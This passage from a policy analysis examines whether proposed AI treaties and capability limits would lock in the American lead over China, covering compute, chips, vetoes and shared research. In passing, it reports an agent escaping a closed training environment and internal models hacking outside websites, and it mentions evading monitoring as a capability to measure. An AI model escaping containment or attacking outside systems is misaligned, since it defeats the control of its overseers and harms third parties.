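To convert this multiple roughly into years, suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by g each year. A run at MIRI's limit would match one of today's runs of 10^26 operations after t years, where g^t = 100, so t = log 100 / log g. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that methods improve about sixfold a year, which gives 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, which gives 4.2 years.

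| Size of the leader's existing model | Multiple of the limit | Years at sixfold a year | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 300 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,500 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The two largest sizes are guesses by Vladimir Nesov, made in a reply to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable, may have taken around 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that the larger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January may take 1.5 × 10^27.

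This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that better methods can fully replace computation, that they improve at a steady rate, and that the trailing state knows everything the leader knows about training. The last assumption favors China. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other developers. If Chinese labs don't know its methods, they would start further behind. But Kaplan wrote that many Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would shorten the wait.

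A halt would not set China back by 2.6 or 4.2 years, because China would keep its existing models, which are perhaps six to nine months behind the American ones. The calculation shows that new training would not help China close that gap, since a model trained from scratch at the limit would probably be worse than the best models China already had.

China could also try to improve its existing models. The draft allows further training of older models, up to 10^23 FLOP per run, which is a thousandth of a 10^26 run. It does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could do a lot of extra training in small steps. But the American inspector would have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, and would have a reason to refuse if they saw a Chinese model catching up.

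The American lead in models could still disappear in other ways. If someone stole or released the best American model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), China would draw level at once, and the United States could not train a better one. Secret training could also end the lead. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden data center with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run in about four months. They think intelligence agencies can probably find sites that large.

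Grandfathering also rewards whoever trains the most before the agreement takes effect. A country that expected a halt next year would have a strong reason to finish its largest runs first, and the United States has far more chips to do so. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path to adoption, with hotlines, disclosures and joint tests of verification before any limits on training. American and Chinese labs could keep advancing during those stages, so a halt would preserve the gap that existed when the limits began, which could be larger or smaller than today's.

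In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that current models could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. But they warn that if someone trains a model that can automate AI research, a treaty will have to restrict how people use it as well as the training of new models. Scher likewise said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that the line would have to move if dangerous models already existed. AI now does much of the work of building new AI, so a halt negotiated today might have to limit use of the most capable models. Since most of those are American, such a limit would take away part of the lead that the agreement preserves by leaving existing models in use.

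### The research ban

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, along with research on methods for training across scattered sites. Without this restriction, if methods improved threefold a year, a training run at the limit would be 27 times as effective after three years and 243 times as effective after five.

If the ban worked perfectly, the years in the table would never pass, and the gap of six to nine months between existing models could last as long as the agreement. If some development continued despite the ban, both countries' new models would slowly improve, and China's would eventually match the old American ones.

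It's also unclear how much the ban covers. The article concerns methods for training AI, but the commentary adds advances in inference algorithms. The difference matters to a country short of chips. If China found a way to run a model with half the computation, it could serve twice as many users with the same data centers. The article appears to allow that, but the commentary suggests the ban is meant to cover it.

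Research on specific applications would remain legal, and the draft encourages it in medicine, materials, industrial automation and robots for particular tasks. China already does well in some of these areas.

### Chips and the tools to make them

MIRI's draft agreement would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each country would submit a list of these clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, including running existing models.

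The draft would not equalize the American and Chinese chip stocks, so the United States could keep its roughly sevenfold advantage. Most American chips would no longer be needed for training and could be used for inference instead. The American advantage in inference could grow in the first months of a halt, because American labs would have more computers than Chinese labs to switch from research to serving customers.

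The draft also does not settle whether China could keep its smuggled chips, which it would have to declare. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Letting China keep them would effectively legalize the smuggling. If the United States demanded them back, China could lose about a third of its compute, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

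Over a longer halt, new chips would matter more than the current stock, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Production could continue in factories that inspectors can monitor. The council could also cap total yearly output, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. The draft doesn't set a number for this cap or specify how to divide the output between countries.

The draft has a presumption of approval for sales between members, so the technical body would normally let them go ahead. But the articles do not require Washington to drop its export controls against China, and permission from an international body does not oblige a government to let its companies sell. The commentary even cites the American controls as a precedent for restrictions on countries outside the agreement. The United States could also use its veto to block the technical body's approval of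 a sale.

The effect on China would depend heavily on what Washington decided:

- If the United States lifted its controls, Chinese companies could replace their old chips with Nvidia's and buy more. The gap in compute could then narrow as fast as China was willing to pay, up to any cap on production.
- If the controls stayed, China would have to rely on Huawei, which makes less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia. The lists of clusters would also make smuggling much harder. As China's older American chips wore out, its share of the world's compute would probably fall.

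The rule for chipmaking tools is stricter. The council would have to approve each transfer unanimously, after considering the risk that the buyer might leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. They explain that chips age quickly, while a factory can supply a country for many years. China is the obvious candidate, and the unanimity rule would in practice let the United States keep the best lithography machines out of China for as long as the halt lasted.

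China might not be allowed to develop such machines itself. The research ban covers "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The draft does not say whether an advancement is measured against the world's best technology or a country's own, and clarifying this could decide whether the gap in chip production lasts or closes. If building a Chinese version of an existing machine counted as an advancement, Huawei would have to abandon its prototype and China would remain dependent on foreign suppliers. If it did not count, China could catch up, because Nvidia and its suppliers would no longer be allowed to improve their products.

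Most of the best AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities. They don't discuss who would be entitled to buy the chips.

### Vetoes and withdrawal

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and MIRI describes it as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could act only when both agreed. This would be a large political gain for China, which now has no say over what American companies train. Under the draft, it could stop any new American training run above 10^22 FLOP.

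Equal vetoes for the United States and China tend to preserve whatever rules are already in force. If China wanted a higher training limit so that it could train models as good as the old American ones, the United States could refuse. China could block a permanent cut in the limit. The head of the technical body can change limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Amendments to the agreement also need both countries' consent. American models and chips would be ahead when the agreement began, so a deadlock would favor the United States.

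The vetoes also weaken the protection against cheating, the other half of Ma Jihua's complaint in the Global Times. The whole council must agree to a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, so with only two members, either country could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services and permanent inspectors at the other's declared sites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But a country that feared hidden American data centers couldn't compel an inspection of them.

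Under MIRI's draft, a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which covers many chips for phones and cars. The United States would lose more data centers by leaving, while China would lose the factories it has built to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. If China found the terms unfair after signing, it could not simply leave and resume the race, so it has good reason to check the terms for any lock-in before it signs.

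Scher and colleagues admit that holding a departing state to these terms would be hard, and they point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centers. The draft doesn't specify whether a departing member keeps its veto during the year of notice. A member that kept its veto could block the council's decisions about its own chips.

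### The earlier draft

The two-country council was a late change. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. That draft sets the same training limits and the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but it would create an international agency in which China had much less power than on the council.

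| Matter | Draft published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus, with vetoes |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days or ask for more time | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
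| Information about those runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to both governments |
| Banned AI research | Includes work on making AI more efficient to use | Narrower in the article, though not in the commentary |
| Cap on chip production | None | Optional |

Under the earlier draft, other states could outvote China. The United States, Britain and France are three of the permanent members, and the ten elected seats would rotate. The United States could also lose votes, including on raising the training limit, so China would have a chance of winning better terms over American objections. The later draft protects China from being outvoted but removes that chance.

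Neither version of MIRI's draft agreement requires anyone to give up existing models or share out chips. The revision gave China more control over the agreement and more information about American methods, but left the material inequality unchanged.

### What the United States would give up

Scher and colleagues say the agreement cedes the American lead but don't explain why, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. American companies would keep models that China could not rebuild, and the United States would keep several times as many chips as China.

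The remark makes more sense if it refers to the lead the United States would have gained by turning its chips into better models. New American and Chinese models would have the same limit, and Chinese inspectors would see how the American ones worked. The old models would also gradually become less useful. To keep a model current, a company has to train it on new information, and under the draft China could block all but the smallest updates.

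So the draft cedes the growth of the American lead and some control over it, but not most of the lead that already exists.

### Extinction and relative position

Scher and his coauthors answer complaints from either country mainly by arguing that the danger of superintelligence outweighs them. They cite a common expert estimate of about a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Governments, they argue, already take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher adds that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its enemies, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else.

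If Chinese leaders accepted this, they would have little reason to join a race to superintelligence, because winning could be as fatal as losing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The warning in Qiushi this November suggests that parts of the Chinese leadership now take the danger more seriously.

The argument is weaker as a defense of these particular terms. It gives both countries a reason to prefer an unequal halt to extinction, but it doesn't determine who makes the concessions. China could answer that if the danger is so great, the United States should be willing to retire its largest models or sell China more chips to get an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept part of this when they write that the strategic interests of both powers "must be accommodated".

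The argument also concerns superintelligence, whereas the lasting inequality under the draft would be in ordinary AI. A Chinese official could be terrified of superintelligence and still object to decades in which American companies had better models and seven times the compute for business and military work. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that AI has real benefits and that "states don't wish to fall behind their rivals". The length of the halt strengthens this objection. One possible condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI, which might prevent the old leader from resuming with its lead intact, but MIRI leaves the conditions open.

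### Inducements for other states

MIRI offers more to countries that are not yet serious competitors. In a reply to critics who doubted that enough countries would join, MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's data centers for beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the tools to make them. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries and, if necessary, impose sanctions and visa bans on them. A small country with few chips of its own would probably do better to join.

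These measures assume that the United States and China have already joined the agreement and are applying pressure together. They would work less well on China. It already faces controls on chips and chipmaking tools, so the threat of losing access to them is weaker than for a country that can buy them freely. It also has its own models and a growing chip industry. The draft allows cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers used to develop superintelligence, but using these against China would risk a war between nuclear powers.

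Scher and colleagues describe members' right to make and own chips as an incentive to join. China can already do much of this without anyone's permission. Reliable access to the best American chips would be worth more to China, but the draft leaves the US government to decide whether to provide it.

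## Banning superintelligence while ordinary AI competition continues

MIRI's draft would stop much ordinary AI development along with superintelligence, because its training limits are set below the level of models that companies already sell. A narrower ban on superintelligence alone would let countries keep competing in chips, applications, robotics, cost and market share, and a state that trails in one of these could still overtake the leader. China would then give up one race rather than accept a permanent rank, so the lock-in objection would be much weaker.

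### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the best-known call for a narrow ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, on October 22, 2025. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The number of signatures soon passed 65,000, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

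The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that lasts until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Neither condition for lifting the ban concerns the balance between countries. The ban has no end date, and whenever it ended, the country with the most chips and the best ordinary models would have a head start in the new race. The second condition also doesn't specify whose public must agree. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A Chinese negotiator would presumably want the decision to end the ban to depend on more than American opinion.

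Everything short of superintelligence would remain legal. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, argues that people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine and productivity, while companies race toward smarter-than-human AI "designed to replace people". The institute instead favors controllable tools that solve specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education.

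Aguirre's alternative, which would allow only tools for specific problems, is stricter than the statement. The statement would allow a general AI agent that could do most office work if it fell short of superintelligence, but such an agent is hardly a tool for a specific problem. A treaty based on Aguirre's alternative would therefore ban far more, possibly including the general-purpose robots that China wants for its factories.

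How soon a narrow ban would affect anyone depends on how close superintelligence is. The blogger Mowshowitz (2025) read the statement as covering actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. Mowshowitz noted that the statement's loudest opponents believe nobody will build superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own reckoning a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time. But according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. If Pachocki is right, the ban could soon constrain the leading labs.

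### China's application-first strategy

A narrow ban seems to suit what China says it wants from AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves the whole economy, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work (Chan, 2026). A national program called AI Plus aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes robotics a major priority, as does a new $138 billion national venture fund.

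Chan describes China as competing at once in efficient models, adoption and physical machines. The writer Scott Alexander describes it as a fast follower, a competitor that lets others pay to discover what works and then copies it cheaply. Neither approach requires China to reach superintelligence first.

Chan also told the committee that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if the competition depended only on compute and the race to AGI. A ban on superintelligence would end the race China is least likely to win while letting it compete in the ones it has chosen. It would also protect China from the worst outcome of losing, because the United States could not advance beyond the ban's limit. For the same reasons, an American official might see the ban as a bad deal.

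This evidence is limited because a government that had dismissed AGI would fund many of the same things as one that merely thought it out of reach for now. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If China has dismissed AGI, it would lose little from a ban, but if it is only held back for now, a ban would take away the option of joining the race once Huawei could supply enough chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about trying to achieve AGI. The Chinese government also aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with being content to follow permanently.

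### Competition below the line

Ordinary competition still rewards whoever has more compute, because every use of AI requires compute for inference. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave the roughly sevenfold American compute advantage in place.

Chinese labs try to make up for having less computing power by using it more efficiently. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parts for each word, and methods that store a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computation to run. If such methods halved the computation Chinese labs needed for a given task, the American advantage in work done would fall from 7:1 to 3.5:1, then return to 7:1 once American labs used the same methods. That might not take long, since Chinese labs publish many of their models with detailed technical reports, and American labs already work on similar techniques.

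Other kinds of competition depend less on Chinese data centers. When a foreign company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines, China gains a user without supplying any compute. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. In robotics, factories and parts matter at least as much as chips. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thinks American firms have some of the best robot software but may struggle to match Chinese production.

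Competition in chips would matter most for lock-in, because America's advantage in compute is the one that would outlast a halt. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, according to figures that Chan cites, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. Chinese chipmakers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chan does not expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future. A narrow ban would at least let China keep trying, but MIRI's draft might stop it by banning research into better AI chips.

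Military and cyber uses are a harder problem. Chan says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack, and a ban on superintelligence would not restrict either country's forces. Even one of the statement's signatories, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, says AI tools should strengthen national security. The internal models that hacked outside websites in July 2026 were not superintelligent.

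A small lag could be dangerous in cyber defense. OpenAI cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders. A country whose models are six months behind would enter that window later than its rival, and until then its networks would be exposed to anyone with better models. Chinese leaders may accept second place in office software more readily than in cyber defense. A ban only on superintelligence would leave them free to catch up but would not protect them in the meantime.

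### Where to draw the line

The institute's texts define superintelligence in two ways. Hardin's announcement defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". The statement's preamble describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that beat everyone at 60 percent of cognitive tasks would meet only the first definition, and it could arrive years before one that met the second.

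Inspectors could not apply either definition directly, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. They would need something to measure in advance, and training compute served fairly well for a while. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. More pretraining reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI finds that this relationship has been breaking down as labs rely more on distillation, synthetic data and later stages of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already pointed out that new laws largely assumed progress through bigger pretraining runs while companies were turning to reasoning at inference time.

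A cautious regulator with an unreliable measure would set a low limit. If later improvements could make a training run as effective as one 100 times larger, a limit meant to prevent superintelligence would have to be one-hundredth of the size at which the drafters expect it. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, companies could still compete in robotics and applications, but the ban on superintelligence would in effect freeze the development of general models.

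Another reason to set the capability limit low is that an AI that was better than people at AI research, but unremarkable at much else, would not be a superintelligence but might be able to build one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into such a researcher. To prevent superintelligence reliably, a treaty might therefore have to set its limit close to the capabilities of today's best American models. As far as models are concerned, that would suit China quite well, because it could still develop its own up to the limit.

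A continuing race in chips would also make the ban harder to keep. If sales of computing power keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, annual sales will be about 16 times today's level in three years. A country that broke the ban would then have far more chips, so it could build superintelligence faster and inspectors would have less warning. People who want the ban to last therefore have a reason to restrict chips too, but that would end the competition that could do most to reduce China's disadvantage.

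### Limits that rise over time

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

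The statement's signatories would forbid all superintelligence until their two conditions hold. Altman and Brockman would allow it up to a limit, so their plan is closer to pacing than to a halt. They want shared rules so that a cautious lab doesn't fall behind the others. They give the example of OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. They say this decision came "at a real competitive cost". They don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

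A rising limit of this kind would constrain the leader first, because it is the same for both states. Suppose the leader is G months of progress ahead of the trailing state, the limit starts H months of progress above the leader, and both states would advance at the same speed without a limit. If the limit rises at a fraction r of that speed, the leader reaches it after H / (1 − r) months and the trailing state after (H + G) / (1 − r) months. Between those dates, the leader can move only as fast as the limit while the trailing state still advances at full speed, so the gap shrinks from G to zero.

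The table uses a gap of six months and a limit that starts three months above the leader.

| Speed at which the limit rises | Leader reaches it after | Trailing state reaches it after |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 3 months | 9 months |
| Half of normal progress | 6 months | 18 months |
| Three quarters of normal progress | 12 months | 36 months |
| Normal progress | Never | Never |

The stricter the limit, the sooner China catches up with the United States in models. The lock-in objection assumes the opposite, that tighter rules preserve the leader's position. Under a fixed limit, the United States would lose its whole lead in models within nine months. If the limit rose as fast as the technology, the gap would stay the same.

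The calculation assumes that the trailing state keeps advancing at the same pace. Chinese labs might slow down once American labs had no newer models for them to distill. But OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to "increasingly approach today's frontier". The calculation also assumes that everyone obeys the same limit. If only American labs adopted it, Chinese labs could catch up and then exceed it, as Bessent and Johnson fear.

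Whether common limits would favor American labs also depends on whose safeguards count. Pachocki, who suggested such limits about a week before Altman and Brockman's essay, would keep them in place until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. If "our" means the whole field, the limit rises for everyone at once. If each lab has to meet the milestone itself, the labs with the best safety research will pass first, and those are probably American, since few Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American labs could then move up to the next limit while Chinese labs waited at the old one, even though the wording was the same for everyone. Sharing methods for monitoring models would largely solve this.

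### Perplexity and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki would use perplexity along with other measurements to decide when a lab has reached a limit. Stanciuc (2026) reported the idea on November 23 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, and Altman and Brockman later called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one eighth, the perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit on ability is set as a minimum perplexity.

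Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. That stage can greatly change what a model can do. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on a general capability score that Anthropic uses:

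| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss, as Lorica notes, stayed roughly the same. A leader could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning under a fixed limit on loss, so a common ceiling would not necessarily bind the leader first. Reinforcement learning takes compute, and the United States has much more compute than China, but DeepSeek-R1 showed that Chinese labs can also use reinforcement learning well.

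Kaplan also objects that labs could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. Larsen and his coauthors give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. A lab could cheat more subtly by making its model give one token in every thousand a probability of 10^-30. This would raise the loss by about 0.07 and the perplexity by about 7 percent, with little effect on most of the model's work.

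Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. They are less sure about honest changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for comparing labs. The choice of texts might cause more trouble between countries, because an English test would understate the ability of a model trained mostly on Chinese.

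The last objection is that limiting pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that labs under a limit would keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use in full. Whenever the limit rose, the lab with the most unused methods could leap to the new level, reopening the gap until the others caught up. American labs would probably have the most because they have more chips for experiments, though methods can leak or be stolen, which would help China. To prevent this build-up, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods. They still favor the proposal, even in its simplest form, because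 it would slow development and governments or labs could improve the standard later.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the last would probably constrain American labs most, since they have the strongest models to use for research. But it would be hard for an outsider to check, because the evidence is in a company's internal records. Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to judge whether a lab has reached a limit. If a limit bound both countries, the judge would need the trust of both governments and access to each country's most closely guarded training methods.

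## Plan A: letting China catch up through shared research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes making every leading AI company publish its methods, so that both governments have access to them. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The report calls this course Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen. It is the most detailed account so far of how a leading state could win the trailing state's consent by letting it catch up.

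In the story, all training stops in 2029, which is a freeze in place. From 2030 the two countries pace development under a common ceiling that they raise together. In 2035 they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and they can leave it there until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. By then dozens of companies in many countries have caught up with the leaders, so the long pause doesn't preserve a large gap between models.

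### From declared chips to equal models

Plan A starts with an inventory of chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year the inventory covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The United States and China send inspectors to each other's sites until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

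Smuggling could spoil this step. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the Chinese government may not know where the chips smuggled into the country are. It then couldn't prove that it was hiding nothing, even if it wanted a deal. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled through 2025 was 3 percent of the world's compute at the time, three times what the plan tolerates.

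During the inventory, companies may run their existing models but not train new ones, and each country installs devices in the other's data centers to check this. China is stuck behind the United States for that year, so the lock-in objection holds during this period. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training resumes only "after a long period of negotiations". If those talks stalled, China would remain under the freeze without the shared research meant to help it catch up.

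The compensation begins in 2030 with total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that everyone can see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code, model designs and experimental results, and can run any experiment those researchers can run. Customers' conversations and the weights of finished models stay private. China would therefore learn how the best American models are made, but it would have to train its own versions.

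Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China". The concession goes well beyond the inspections in MIRI's draft. Because no lab could keep a new method to itself, sharing research would also prevent the build-up of unused methods that Larsen and colleagues feared under OpenAI's proposed limits.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train models up to the ceiling in monitored data centers and make them available worldwide. As with the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, the leader reaches the ceiling first and has to wait. Under Plan A, the trailing country also advances faster because it can read how the leader got there.

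| Matter | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Research on stronger AI | Banned | Published |
| Limit on new models | Fixed far below today's best | Rises for both countries together |
| Gap in models | Lasts, because old models stay the best | Closes as new models overtake old ones |
| Chips | Ratio depends on American export policy | Agreed shares for each country |
| New data centers | In monitored sites | In countries where the rival could destroy them |

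### The split of compute

Plan A favors progress that comes more from added compute than from better methods, because a government can switch off a data center but can't recall a published idea. It also assumes that either country might run a secret project, which could copy published methods but would have few chips. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million in early 2029. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

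If progress depends on compute, the division of compute is the deal's most important term for lock-in. In the scenario, the United States gets 35 percent of compute, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. Kokotajlo presents this as a concession to Washington, since the deal "locks in a bit of a compute advantage over China".

Plan A would be a large concession to Beijing compared with today's figures, though. It would halve the American share of the world's compute, double the Chinese share, and cut the ratio between them from seven to one to less than two to one. Chips made before the deal would hardly affect this, because the 200 million H100-equivalents of early 2029 would be only a third of 1 percent of the world's 60 billion by 2034. Planned Obsolescence also predicts that the American advantage in compute will shrink.

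The split also has a disadvantage for China, because it formally commits the country to second place. A Chinese planner who expects Huawei to catch up in chips, as Chinese companies did in electric cars, would see the 20 percent share as a cap on China's rise, while one who expects Huawei's output to stay at a few percent of Nvidia's would see it as a generous offer.

Equal models and fixed shares of compute still would not guarantee equal growth. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have increased by a factor of (2.5 / 2)^10, or about nine. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, and limit it to one doubling a year. These growth rates are the most speculative part of the scenario. But if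 AI speeds up growth at all, a small difference in how well two countries use the same models could open a gap again after the treaty had closed it.

### Why a losing country might want a tie

Alexander argues that the Chinese would have reason to consent because they are behind, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". This reverses the lock-in objection, since China would draw level under Plan A but remain second if the race continued.

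A small calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose each country values winning the race at 1, a tie at one half, and losing at 0, and gets nothing if people lose control of AI. Let p be the chance that China would win the race, s the chance that people would keep control of AI during a race, and t the same chance under the deal. Racing is worth p × s to China and (1 − p) × s to the United States. The deal is worth t / 2 to each. The table assumes that both countries put p at 20 percent.

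| Belief about control | Race, for China | Race, for the United States | Deal, for each | Who prefers the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger (s and t are both 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Only China |
| s is 0.25, t is 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Both |
| s is 0.55, t is 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Only China |

The middle row uses estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors. In the last row, 55 percent is the estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, the author least worried about a race, and 81 percent is the highest that any of the authors gives for Plan A. The values for winning and tying are invented, so only the pattern matters. China prefers the tie in every row. The United States prefers it only if a race is much more dangerous than the deal, and the authors' estimates differ enough to change which outcome it prefers.

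This agrees with Kokotajlo's guess that the United States is more likely to refuse than China, because a country in the lead finds it easier to believe that things are fine. Kokotajlo thinks Americans have other reasons to accept. A race could start a war with China, and it could give a president or a company's chief executive who controlled superintelligence the means to end American democracy.

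### Whether China thinks it is losing

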